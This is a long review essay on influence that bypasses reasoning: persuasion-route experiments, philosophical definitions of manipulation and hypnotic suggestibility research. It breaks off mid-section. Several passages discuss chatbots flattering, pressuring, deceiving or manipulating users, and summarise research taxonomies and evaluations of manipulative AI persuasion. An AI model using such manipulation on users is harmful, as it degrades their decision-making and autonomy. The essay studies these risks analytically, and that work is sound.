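# Persuasion that bypasses deliberation: hypnotic suggestion, social pressure and influence by AI

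## What it means for influence to bypass deliberation

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people believe or do by communicating with them. Much of it works through argument, in which the listener hears a reason, weighs it against what they already know, and accepts or rejects the conclusion. But people also change their minds and behaviour without weighing reasons much, as when they respond to a hypnotist's suggestion, go along with a group, obey someone in authority, or give in to a person they are attached to.

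Chatbots have given these old topics in psychology new practical interest. A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, and it can flatter users, pressure them, pose as an expert or supply facts for as long as they keep typing. Experiments are needed to determine how much of its influence bypasses the user's reasoning and how much works through it, but their results are hard to interpret without some idea of what counts as bypassing. Here, deliberation means consciously weighing reasons for and against a claim or action before accepting it.

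### One request made four ways

Suppose a doctor wants a patient to start taking tablets for high blood pressure. She could give him a reason by telling him that people who took the drug in trials had fewer strokes. She could make a suggestion, which is a communication that invites a change in experience, belief or action without giving grounds for it: "Each morning, as the kettle boils, you will find your hand going to the packet." She could sit him down with a group of patients who all take the tablets. Or she could order him to take one a day, starting tomorrow.

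When the doctor gives a reason, the patient can inspect it. He can ask how large the trials were and whether the people in them resembled him, and he can decide that the answer isn't good enough. Rational persuasion is influence by facts and reasons that the target can inspect and reject. If the doctor invented the trials, her words still have the form of an argument, but she is deceiving him, which means deliberately causing him to believe something false. If she threatens to withhold his other medicines unless he follows the order, she is coercing him, because no one could reasonably expect him to resist.

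Manipulation is harder to classify. Roughly, it is influence that works by avoiding or weakening the target's reasoning, but philosophers disagree about any more exact definition. The patients' group shows why, because the same meeting can influence a patient in two ways at once. If he follows the group because eleven people in it tolerate the tablets well, he is responding to evidence about the tablets, and psychologists call this informational influence. If he gives way because it would be embarrassing to refuse while they look at him expectantly, the influence is normative, meaning that he wants approval or at least wants to avoid disapproval.

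A patient might take tablets while thinking them useless. Psychologists distinguish compliance (going along outwardly) from private acceptance (coming to believe). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) retells a medical case of this kind from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A physician makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the patient, still unconvinced, agrees in order to stay on good terms with him. The physician's pressure would look successful in a pill count, but a private questionnaire would show that the patient was still unconvinced. Any experiment on social pressure has to measure behaviour, private belief or both.

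### Two routes to a changed mind

By the late 1970s, research on persuasion had produced confusing results. An expert or likable speaker changed opinions in some experiments but not in others. Two groups of social psychologists proposed much the same explanation, that people process messages in two ways and are persuaded by different things in each.

In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people can be persuaded by two routes. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. On the central route, a person considers the arguments carefully and changes their attitude according to how good those arguments seem. On the peripheral route, the person takes a position because of a cue in the situation, such as the speaker's fame, without much thought about the issue. Which route someone takes depends on whether they are motivated and able to think about the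 arguments. Attitudes formed on the central route tend to last longer and predict behaviour better.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished systematic processing, in which people evaluate the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply simple rules learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right", "people generally agree with people they like" and "if the rest of the audience dislikes the message, something is probably wrong with it". These rules save effort, but they sometimes lead people to accept a message they would have rejected after scrutiny, or the reverse. Chaiken expected people to scrutinise the arguments when a correct opinion mattered to them and to rely on simple rules when it didn't.

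The two models overlap so much that textbooks often treat them as one, but one difference matters here. Chaiken's heuristic listener is still trying to work out whether the conclusion is true, only with less effort. Petty and Cacioppo's peripheral route also includes attitude changes that are hard to describe as judgements, such as those produced when an experimenter pairs a message with food or pain.

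In Chaiken's first experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator gave either two or six arguments for a proposal, after saying either that he enjoyed working with undergraduates or that he found them irresponsible. Students who expected to discuss the proposal later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likability made no difference to them. Students who expected to discuss another topic were influenced by his likability but not by the number of arguments. A telephone survey about ten days later gave some support to the idea that opinions based on content last longer than opinions based on the speaker. One weakness of the design is that the number of arguments might itself have worked as a cue, since a person can notice that a list is long without reading it.

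### The 1981 experiment

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor was considering policy changes, and asked them to rate recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. Every student heard the same man recommend that seniors pass a comprehensive exam before graduating.

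Using this cover story, the experimenters varied three things independently. They told half the students that changes would come the following year, when the exam would affect them, and the other half that changes would come in ten years. They attributed the statement either to a class at a local high school or to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, with half the students given each source. Half the students heard strong arguments supported by statistics and other data, such as that test scores had stopped falling at universities that introduced the exam. The other half heard weak arguments, such as the story of a friend who took a similar exam and now had a prestigious job.

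The table gives the students' average attitude to the exam. Zero is the average across the whole study, and one unit is roughly one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary around an average.

| | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, non-expert source | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, non-expert source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
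| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam was a year away, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 units on average, and naming the Carnegie Commission as the source instead of the school class added only about 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, strong arguments added about 0.3 units and the Carnegie name about 0.7. The students heard the same voice and, within each column pair, the same words, but only those facing the exam in a year had a stake in the answer.

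The experiment is elegantly designed, and people have relied on it rather heavily. Each of its eight conditions had about 18 students, and the finding that expertise matters more at low relevance was barely significant at the conventional 5% level. A comparison group of 18 students who heard no message, recruited about two years later, averaged −0.18. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about an imminent exam differed reliably from this comparison group. So the experiment shows that students with little at stake agreed more when the source was prestigious, but not that the prestigious source changed the views they would have held without a message. Petty and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from students turning against a proposal because schoolchildren wrote it.

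The strength of the arguments also affected how expert the author seemed, so argument and cue were not fully separate. Students who heard strong arguments rated the author's qualifications at 7.6 on an 11-point scale, while those who heard weak arguments rated them at 4.9. The actual difference in credentials produced a smaller gap, 6.8 against 5.7. People apparently infer expertise from a good argument, which makes it harder to tell how much of a fluent chatbot's influence comes from its content and how much from appearing knowledgeable.

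In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern with magazine advertisements. Endorsements by sports celebrities had more effect on students who had little involvement with the product. Ability matters as well as motivation. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) found that people who could draw on relevant knowledge seemed to use it to criticise a message, while people who could not relied more on external cues. By that reasoning, someone who consults a chatbot because they know nothing about a subject is poorly equipped to check what it tells them.

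In the doctoral thesis *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff pooled earlier studies, argued that the elaboration likelihood model had serious limits, and preferred a model based on Daniel Kahneman's theory of attention. A personal stake can also make people think harder about a message but still leave them biased. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a later dissertation, says that results have been "somewhat unstable" in studies testing whether a stake makes people process messages without bias.

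### Reading the size of an effect

The differences in the table are in standard deviations, which suit attitude scales. Other studies report a correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. In the 1981 experiment, the two attitude questionnaires correlated at .75, so a student who scored one standard deviation above average on one would typically score three quarters of a standard deviation above average on the other. Among students who heard the strong arguments, the number of arguments they could recall correlated with agreement at .05, so recalling one standard deviation more arguments predicted only a twentieth of a standard deviation more agreement. Presumably their evaluation of the arguments influenced these students, since the number they remembered made so little difference.

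For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use an odds ratio. Suppose 20 of 100 patients accept the tablets after a plain request, and 50 of 100 accept after meeting the unanimous group. The odds of accepting are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the first case and 50 to 50, or 1, in the second. The odds ratio is 1 divided by 0.25, which is 4, but the proportion who accepted was only 2.5 times as high. Anyone who reads "four times the odds" as "four times as many people" will overestimate the effect, sometimes badly, so it helps to have the percentages too.

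### Does manipulation bypass reason?

The philosophical distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation does not match the psychological distinction between the central and peripheral routes to persuasion.

One difficulty is deciding how literally to take the word "bypass". The usual examples are hypnosis and subliminal advertising, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the power of both. If bypassing means producing behaviour with no input from deliberation, then guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure don't qualify, since the victim of a guilt trip is thinking hard about what to do. If it means any non-rational influence, the definition is far too broad, because it includes showing graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end, and wearing a good suit to an interview.

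Another difficulty is that manipulators can use good reasons. Suppose the doctor earns a commission on each prescription. She quotes the real trials accurately because she has noticed that this patient likes numbers, and she would have quoted a horoscope to a patient who liked horoscopes. The patient reasons well from true premises, but many people would still say she manipulated him. Moti Gorin, whose view the encyclopedia surveys, holds that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons but need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality. Massimo Renzo goes further and argues that manipulators depend on their targets' capacity to act for reasons and exploit it for their own ends.

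The main difficulty in interpreting the experiments is that following an expert or a majority is often reasonable. Nobody has time to examine every argument they encounter. A student who has no stake in an exam requirement ten years away, and who takes a national commission more seriously than a school class, is hardly irrational. In Chaiken's terms, the student has balanced effort against reliability and may have got the balance right. An effect of source expertise therefore shows that people did not rely on the arguments alone. Whether someone bypassed their reasoning depends on further facts, starting with whether the expert was really an expert.

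### Faulty states, hidden influence and indifference

Robert Noggle's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, focuses on the state in which influence leaves the target. Beliefs, desires and emotions have norms. For example, a belief should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and fear should fit the danger. In a 1996 paper, Noggle defined manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of those norms. By this standard, a doctor manipulates a patient by terrifying him over a trivial risk of stroke, but not by frightening him in proportion to the risk. The account also handles experts sensibly, because deferring to them is a fault only when their expertise is fake.

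The view that manipulation works by inducing mistakes has trouble explaining pressure. A teenager who nags for a phone until the parent gives in may not have caused any false belief or unfitting emotion. Noggle replies in a 2025 book that people who yield to manipulative pressure act against their own better judgement, so pressure and trickery both work by inducing a mistake. It isn't obvious that this is always true, because a parent who buys the phone to get a quiet house may have judged the matter correctly.

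Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that covertly subverts another person's power to decide. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that the manipulator targets and exploits weaknesses in how the person makes decisions. This account fits the online cases that worried them, in which a system knows far more about its user than the user knows about the system, but it fits the nagging teenager badly because nagging isn't hidden. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their work, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy should be tested rather than assumed.

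For Michael Klenk, whether influence is manipulative depends on how the influencer chose the method. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk agrees that manipulation is sometimes overt and defines it as influence that is careless about whether the method reveals reasons to the target. The word "carelessness" misled people because it made manipulators sound lazy, when many of them plan with great care, so Klenk replaced it with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*. The doctor on commission is a clear case, because she happened to give a good reason but its quality played no part in her choice.

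The indifference account also fits machines better than the alternatives do, because it does not require a wish to mislead. Software that tests many messages and keeps the ones that hold users longest selects them without regard to whether they reveal reasons. However, one cannot detect indifference by studying the target. If one patient hears advice from a conscientious doctor and another hears the same words from a doctor on commission, they will react identically, and an experimenter who measures only the patients will see no difference. To detect indifference, one has to look at how the message was selected, which for a chatbot means its training and instructions.

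### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

AI developers need definitions they can apply to a transcript. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google, tries to provide them. It defines persuasion as influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist. This distinguishes persuasion from coercion and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. The paper then divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and treats deception as a form of manipulation.

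On one account, an AI system's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Output is manipulative if it is likely to have such effects by exploiting cognitive biases and rules of thumb or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Neither definition mentions intent, which avoids an argument about whether an AI system can intend anything. Reasons given in a language or jargon that the listener can't follow also count as manipulation, even if they look like rational persuasion.

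The taxonomy's most useful distinction is between process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, and manipulation causes it even when things turn out well. Outcome harm is any bad result of the influence, and rational persuasion can cause it too. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good arguments to feed a child a nutritious meal, but doesn't know the child is allergic to an ingredient. Conversely, a coach who shames a client into exercising may improve the client's health and still cause process harm.

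They focus on process partly because outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They rank mechanisms by their risk of process harm, with deception and manipulative strategies (gaslighting, threats, fearmongering, social conformity pressure) at the top. Human-like presentation, building trust and rapport, and changing how choices appear are in the middle. Personalisation is at the bottom, because fitting a sound argument to a listener's concerns doesn't impair their judgement.

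The paper bases its ranking more on argument and literature review than on measurement, and calls it inexact. It also concedes that rational and manipulative elements are hard to separate in practice. Its definition depends heavily on the word "exploiting". A chatbot relies on a rule of thumb both when it truthfully reports what most cardiologists recommend and when it cites cardiologists who don't exist. Checking for misrepresentation distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't help with a chatbot that reports the majority view truthfully and leaves out the good reasons a minority has for disagreeing.

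*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind study, measured process and outcome separately. It found that how often a model used manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. The European Union bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

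### Three tests for an experiment

Most of these definitions depend on something an experimenter can't observe directly, so no single study will show that an influence was manipulative. Studies can answer narrower questions, three of which are worth asking about any claim that an influence bypasses deliberation.

1. *Does the effect remain when the arguments stay constant?* In the 1981 experiment the credited author changed and the tape did not, so any difference between the expert and non-expert conditions came from something other than the arguments. A comparison between a chatbot that talks and a leaflet that says different things can't establish this, because the chatbot may simply have had more to say. Passing the test doesn't make an influence improper, however, since real expertise passes it too.

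2. *Does the effect ignore argument quality?* If weak arguments move people as far as strong ones, their evaluation of the arguments is probably not doing the work. When the exam was close, quality mattered enormously, and when it was remote, it mattered much less. Researchers need deliberately bad arguments to run this test, and a study that uses only good ones leaves the question open. It also makes sense only where there are arguments to vary, so for a bare suggestion or an order the nearest equivalent is to add a reason and see whether anything changes.

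3. *Does the effect survive the target's learning how it works?* The philosopher Alan Strudler described manipulation as changing behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. Invented trials stop persuading the patient once he learns that the doctor invented them. Real trials are still there after he finds out that she quoted them because he likes numbers.

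Social pressure can also keep working after a person recognizes it. The patient may know that he is taking the tablets because eleven people were looking at him, and still go on taking them. Asking him in private some weeks later whether he thinks the tablets do him any good would help to show whether he was pressured or convinced by a reason.

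## How hypnotic suggestion works and how it is measured

Hypnosis, the standard example of influence that bypasses reasoning, is unusually well measured because psychologists have been giving people much the same tests since around 1960. A session starts with an induction, usually instructions to relax and concentrate on the hypnotist's voice, followed by a series of suggestions. Hypnotic suggestibility is how strongly a person responds to these suggestions. In *Hypnosis and top-down regulation of consciousness*, Terhune, Cleeremans and colleagues distinguish suggestions from instructions by their wording. "Raise your hand" is an instruction, while "your hand will raise" is a suggestion because it describes something that will happen to the person.

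### A test session

Most research relies on two tests published in 1962. The Harvard Group Scale of Hypnotic Susceptibility is for groups, and Form C of the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale is for one person at a time. Each consists of an induction and 12 suggestions of varying difficulty.

In *Taxometric evidence for a dimensional latent structure of hypnotic suggestibility*, Reshetnikov and Terhune (2022) gave the Harvard scale to groups in a large auditorium. Terhune first corrected some myths about hypnosis, then took everyone through a relaxation induction. In one of the easier suggestions, participants hold out an arm and are told it is growing heavy. In another, they interlock their fingers, are told they are so tightly locked that "you wonder very much if you could take your fingers and hands apart", and then try to separate them. The harder suggestions include noticing a fly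 that isn't there and forgetting what happened during the session. Afterwards, participants mark in a booklet which suggestions they responded to, using descriptions of what an onlooker would have seen.

On the Stanford scale, the hypnotist gives one point for each suggestion the person passes. *Preliminary study of relationships between hypnotic susceptibility and personality disorder functioning styles* lists the criteria. If the suggestion is that a hand is heavy, the hand has to sink at least 15 cm in ten seconds. If it is that an arm is stiff, the arm has to bend less than 5 cm while the person tries to bend it. If it is that a mosquito is present, any grimace or movement counts.

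The table shows how 584 people did on the Harvard scale in Reshetnikov and Terhune's study. Each pass rate is the average number of suggestions passed of one kind, divided by the number of suggestions of that kind. Participants also rated how involuntary each response felt, from 1 (voluntary) to 5 (automatic), with 0 for no experience.

| Kind of suggestion | Example | Average pass rate | Average involuntariness |
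| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movement (4) | An outstretched arm grows heavy | 73% | 3.4 |
| Inability to move (5) | The fingers will not come apart | 46% | 2.4 |
| Perception and later response (2) | A fly buzzes nearby | 20% | 0.7 |
| Amnesia (1) | The session is forgotten | 12% | 1.8 |

The tests are crude in some ways. Acunzo and Terhune point out in *A critical review of standardized measures of hypnotic suggestibility* that the heavy-arm suggestion has no control condition, so nobody knows how many arms would have sunk anyway, since arms get tired. Most scales also test each suggestion only once. On an older test that gave people seven chances to respond to a cue by blurting out a particular word, 64% never did, 12% did so five times or more, and the rest did so one to four times. A single trial would have classified many people in that last group more or less by chance.

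Some people pass test items by simply playing along. In *French Norms for the Harvard Group Scale of Hypnotic Susceptibility, Form A*, counting "entirely voluntary" responses as failures significantly lowered pass rates on some items. Newer scales measure experience as well as behaviour to separate compliance from a genuine response.

### Who responds, and for how long

Total scores roughly follow a bell curve. In Reshetnikov and Terhune's sample, the average was 5.75 out of 12, with a standard deviation of 2.51. Researchers usually estimate that 10–15% of people are high responders. Terhune and colleagues give a similar share for low responders and describe everyone else as moderately responsive.

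The sizes of these groups depend on the cutoff scores. A common convention, which *Intimate relationships and hypnosis* follows, counts scores of 9 to 12 as high and 0 to 4 as low. If scores followed a bell curve with the average and spread above, about 14% of people would be high and 31% low, so the low group would be twice as large as it is usually described.

Researchers have tested whether high responders are a separate kind of person, with some mechanism that other people lack, or whether suggestibility varied continuously. A 1996 analysis of several large data sets by Jonathan Oakman and Erik Woody found signs of a separate group. Reshetnikov and Terhune tested the idea again with newer methods. They simulated one set of data in which suggestibility varied continuously and another that contained a distinct group, then compared the real scores with both. Their index runs from 0 to 1,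 and values below 0.45 favour a continuum. The average was below 0.45 for both behaviour and involuntariness, whether they assumed that the distinct group made up 10% or 15% of people.

That favours a continuum but doesn't quite settle the matter. The behavioural scores failed one or two of the method's own suitability checks, and one of the three component measures was often ambiguous. But the involuntariness scores, which are closer to what makes hypnosis interesting, passed all the checks.

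Hypnotic suggestibility also changes little over decades. Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo (1989), in *On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period*, retested 50 people who had first taken a Stanford test as students between 1958 and 1962. Scores correlated at .64 over 10 years, .82 over 15 and .71 over 25. The median individual change was only one point out of 12.

Other retests found less stable scores. *The influence of experience and modality of presentation* cites a Polish sample whose Harvard scores correlated at .69 on the same day but only .58 after eight weeks. In *Is hypnotic suggestibility a stable trait?* (2008), scores fell significantly at the second session, apparently because participants had lost interest. The average can fall while the ranking stays the same, since everyone can drop a point and keep their place. But the drop does suggest that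 a score reflects willingness to engage on the day as well as a lasting ability. The 2008 experiment also found that a recorded induction worked as well as a live one.

### What the induction adds

The induction is the part of hypnosis that films dramatize with a swinging watch and a countdown. Since 1930, researchers have tested what it contributes by giving the same suggestions with and without it.

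Kirsch, Cardeña and colleagues (2011), in *Definitions of hypnosis and hypnotizability and their relation to suggestion and suggestibility*, summarised the results on behalf of 12 researchers who disagreed about most other questions. People can experience all the same suggestions without an induction as they can after one. Inductions increase responsiveness only slightly. People's scores with and without an induction correlate almost as highly as their scores from two sittings of the same test. The paper compares the induction to the friendly chat before an intelligence test, which raises scores a little but doesn't change what the test measures.

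In 1966, Ernest Hilgard and Charles Tart tested whether people given no induction enter hypnosis on their own, by asking participants about their state during the experiment. Fewer than 1% of those told simply to imagine the suggested effects reported feeling hypnotised, compared with 32% of those who had an induction. People responded to suggestions in both conditions.

Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*, estimate that a hypnotic induction increases response to suggestion by around 10%, and attribute the increase to the word "hypnosis". Yet removing the word can also increase response. The Phenomenological Control Scale presents similar suggestions as a test of the ability to create experiences, without an induction or any mention of hypnosis. Schiltenwolf, Schreiter and Lush (2026),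 in *Norms for a German version of the Phenomenological Control Scale*, report that people score higher on it than on the hypnosis scale it was adapted from, mainly because low scorers move towards the middle. Schiltenwolf and colleagues suspect that some people hold back when they think a response would show that they are gullible.

In a sample of 299 people who listened to recordings at home, the suggestions followed the familiar order of difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 5, the suggestion of a heavy hand averaged 3.6, a rigid arm 2.9, an imaginary mosquito 1.5 and amnesia 1.2. When participants were shown three coloured balls and told there were only two, the average was 0.3.

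An induction may still matter for some responses. Stuart Derbyshire and colleagues found that suggestions to change pain produced more compelling experiences, and stronger changes in brain activity, after an induction than without one. But most of what people call hypnosis is responsiveness that the hypnotized person already had before the induction.

### Doing something without feeling that one is doing it

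When a person's arm rises in response to a hypnotic suggestion, the person has understood the words and is using their own muscles to follow them. Yet to the person, the movement seems to happen by itself. Any theory of hypnosis has to explain how both can be true, and the person's own account of the experience is hard to check.

Patrick Haggard and colleagues tried to measure indirectly whether suggested movements feel involuntary. They had people watch a rotating clock hand and say when their finger moved. People tend to judge that their voluntary movements happened earlier than they did. When the finger moved by suggestion, their estimates differed significantly from that pattern and were closer to those they gave when the finger was moved for them. Someone who said the movement felt involuntary only to be polite would be unlikely to match this timing error as well.

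Hilgard, who helped develop the Stanford scales, used dissociation to explain why responses to suggestion feel involuntary. He proposed that several mental systems control behaviour, and that hypnosis cuts one of them off from the part of the mind that reports on experience. The cut-off system carries out the suggestion, and it should also register things that the person denies feeling. Hilgard claimed to find this "hidden observer" in some people, who reported little pain at first but gave higher ratings when he addressed a hidden part of them. But asking for a hidden part is itself a suggestion, and critics found that these reports depended on what the experimenter led people to expect.

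Irving Kirsch argued that expecting an involuntary response is enough to produce it, much as expecting relief from a sugar pill can bring some relief. His explanation does not require a division of the mind. If he is right, anything that changes expectations should change responses, and two people with the same expectations should respond alike. In the 2008 retest study, expectations accounted for a sizable share of the differences between people but left much unexplained. Someone who confidently expects a hallucination may still see nothing.

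Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner proposed the theory of cold control, in which the person intends to lift the arm and does so in the normal way, but is not accurately aware of intending it. The name refers to this control without the usual awareness. The theory makes two testable predictions. Hypnosis should not give people abilities they lack when they try deliberately, because it changes only their awareness of the intention. And anything that makes people worse at noticing their own intentions should make them more suggestible.

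Dienes, Peter Lush and others have since extended this idea under the name phenomenological control, the ability to shape one's own experience to fit a goal or expectation without noticing that one is doing it. Expectations play a smaller role here than in Kirsch's theory. They affect which experience people think the situation calls for, but a stable ability determines who can produce it. On this account, hypnosis is only one setting in which people use the ability, so suggestibility scores should also predict strange experiences where nobody has mentioned hypnosis.

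According to Terhune and colleagues, nearly all theories of hypnotic suggestion now hold that people carry out suggestions through some form of top-down control, in which expectations and goals shape perception and action. Zahedi, Lynn and Sommer (2024), in *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions*, add that people respond by mentally simulating the suggested event and turning down the sensory signals that contradict it.

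### The Stroop effect and pain

People are slower to name the colour of ink when it spells the name of a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. This is the Stroop effect, and it is hard to avoid because practised readers read automatically. In 2002 Amir Raz and colleagues gave 16 highly suggestible and 16 less suggestible people a posthypnotic suggestion, which takes effect after the hypnosis session, that the words on the screen would look like meaningless symbols in a foreign language. The Stroop effect disappeared in the highly suggestible group but not in the other.

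Later experiments confirmed that the suggestion works, though usually less completely. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* reports that it has repeatedly been found to halve the interference in highly suggestible people. In 2006, Raz and colleagues found that the suggestion had similar effects with and without an induction, which fits the wider evidence that the induction matters little.

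The result is a problem for cold control. If hypnosis adds no abilities, people should be able to reduce the interference on purpose. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* tested ways to do this outside hypnosis, mostly with students of ordinary suggestibility (10 of the 57 whose data counted in the first experiment scored high for suggestibility). Looking away from the word and blurring one's vision both reduced the interference a great deal. But neither made people faster on the conflicting words, which the suggestion does, so highly suggestible people are probably doing something else. Dienes and Perner's prediction partly holds, since deliberate effort can reduce the interference, but nobody has shown that it can do so in the same way as the suggestion.

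Zahedi and colleagues argue that the suggestion improves control and does not switch off reading. Recordings of brain activity and pupil size indicate that people prepare more actively for each trial. Suggestions can also improve performance on working-memory tasks, whereas blocking incoming information would worsen it. This is almost the opposite of the popular idea that hypnotised people lose control of their minds.

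Pain relief is the effect of hypnotic suggestion with the most practical value. In 2019 Trevor Thompson and colleagues pooled 85 controlled experiments in which researchers applied heat, cold, pressure or other painful stimuli to a total of 3,632 healthy volunteers. When researchers directly suggested pain relief, pain fell by 42% in highly suggestible people, by 29% in people of medium suggestibility, and only a little in people with low suggestibility.

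Those are large reductions, but most of the control conditions involved no treatment, so the comparison doesn't show that hypnosis works better than a convincing placebo. It also can't fully separate less pain from lower ratings given to please the experimenter, because volunteers who have just heard that their hand is going numb know what the experimenter hopes they will say. The results depend heavily on suggestibility, which makes it less likely that volunteers were only trying to please, unless suggestible people are also more eager to please. The link with suggestibility seems weaker in patients, and Acunzo and Terhune describe the standard scales as relatively poor at predicting who will benefit from treatment.

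### The rubber hand dispute

Demand characteristics are cues that let participants guess what an experiment is about. Psychologists usually worry that these cues make people say what the experimenter wants to hear. Lush and colleagues raise the possibility that some people instead pick up on the cues and then really have the expected experience.

Researchers tested this on the rubber hand illusion. The participant's own hand is hidden, a rubber hand lies in view, and an experimenter strokes both with brushes. When the strokes are in time with each other, many people report feeling the touch on the rubber hand, or feeling that it is their own. The standard explanation is that the brain combines sight and touch and is misled by the match. As a control, experimenters stroke the two hands out of time, which weakens the illusion.

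Lush and colleagues measured the suggestibility of 353 people who went through both procedures. When the strokes coincided, each extra point of suggestibility (on a scale from 0 to 5) was associated with a 0.57-point rise in agreement with statements describing the rubber hand illusion (on a scale from −3 to 3). Suggestibility accounted for about 9% of the differences between people, a correlation of about .3. A single hypnosis item correlates about as strongly with a person's total score, so by this measure the rubber hand illusion is comparable to another hypnotic suggestion.

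Henrik Ehrsson and colleagues replied that suggestibility didn't predict the difference in ratings between the two procedures, which they considered the measure of interest. In the control group, the slope relating suggestibility to this difference was almost exactly zero. Suggestible people gave higher ratings in both conditions, but people with low suggestibility also reported the illusion. Ehrsson interprets this to mean that suggestible people may be readier to report odd experiences, while the timing of the strokes affects everyone.

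Lush and Seth (2022), in *Reply to: No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, argue that stroking the real and rubber hands out of time is a bad control because people don't expect it to work. In the original control group, participants' expectations averaged 0.7 for matching strokes and −0.6 for mismatched ones, and their reports of what they felt averaged 0.9 and −0.7. If everyone expects the same difference, suggestible people can produce it by having the experience and others by adjusting their answers, so suggestibility will not predict the size of the difference.

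This reply saves the theory but makes it harder to refute. A gap that grew with suggestibility would have counted as evidence for phenomenological control, but a gap that doesn't grow now counts as evidence for demand characteristics in general. People might also predict the illusion correctly simply because they know roughly how their senses work. Lush and colleagues tried to change expectations directly by telling one group that mismatched strokes would produce the illusion, but the participants don't seem to have believed them. The study therefore can't establish whether expectations cause the experience.

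Ehrsson's side has a testable explanation of the shared correlation. *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* speculates that suggestibility might make people combine the sight of the rubber hand more strongly with the felt position of their own. Turning the rubber hand to an impossible angle should prevent that combination, so the explanation would fail if suggestible people still gave higher ratings. Until someone runs such a test, it seems fair to say that suggestibility influences what people report in these experiments, but that nobody has shown it produces the whole illusion.

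### What remains of deliberation

A suggestion bypasses deliberation in a narrow sense, because it gives the person no reasons to weigh. But the person still has to understand it and go along with it, and Zahedi and colleagues explicitly describe the participant as cooperative and willing. In the Stroop experiments, people followed the rules and named the colours throughout. Even suggested amnesia mostly affects conscious recall, and traces of the events remain in memory and can influence behaviour.

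People misperceive only their own part in what is happening, so the arm they are lifting seems to lift itself. They can have this feeling while knowing that they are in a psychology experiment and that no balloon is attached to their wrist.

The effect also occurs when people know what is being tested. Participants taking the Phenomenological Control Scale are told that it tests their ability to create experiences, and they respond at least as well as they do under hypnosis.

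Posthypnotic suggestions about food affect deliberation more directly. Zahedi and colleagues report experiments in which a suggestion to prefer healthy food shifted people's choices and made them quicker to reject unhealthy items. Participants could still compare the options, but the suggestion had changed how much they wanted each one.

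## Whether hypnotic suggestion can change beliefs or compel actions

The volunteers whose food choices shifted after a posthypnotic suggestion had agreed to take part and had little reason to resist. Persuaders usually want something harder, such as changing the mind of someone who hasn't consented, or getting people to do what they would normally refuse to do. Many people think hypnosis can do this. *Myths and Misconceptions About Hypnosis and Suggestion* (Lynn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of college students in four countries, in which 44% agreed that a deeply hypnotised person is "robot-like" and goes along automatically with the hypnotist, and 36% agreed that people cannot resist suggestions given during hypnosis.

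### Are hypnotisable people easier to influence?

If responsiveness to hypnosis reflected a general susceptibility to influence, people who score high on a hypnosis scale would also be more easily swayed by leading questions, sales talk and group pressure. Stein, Faerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the domain of suggestion*, tested part of this idea by pooling 55 correlations between suggestibility tests from 18 studies.

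They sorted the tests into two kinds. In a direct test, people know that someone is giving them suggestions, as on the hypnosis scales and on similar scales without an induction. In an indirect test, the influence is hidden. People think the test measures their memory or eyesight, while the experimenter includes a false detail in a question or says that a light is getting brighter when it isn't. Most of the indirect tests measured interrogative suggestibility, the tendency to accept leading questions and to change answers under pressure from a questioner.

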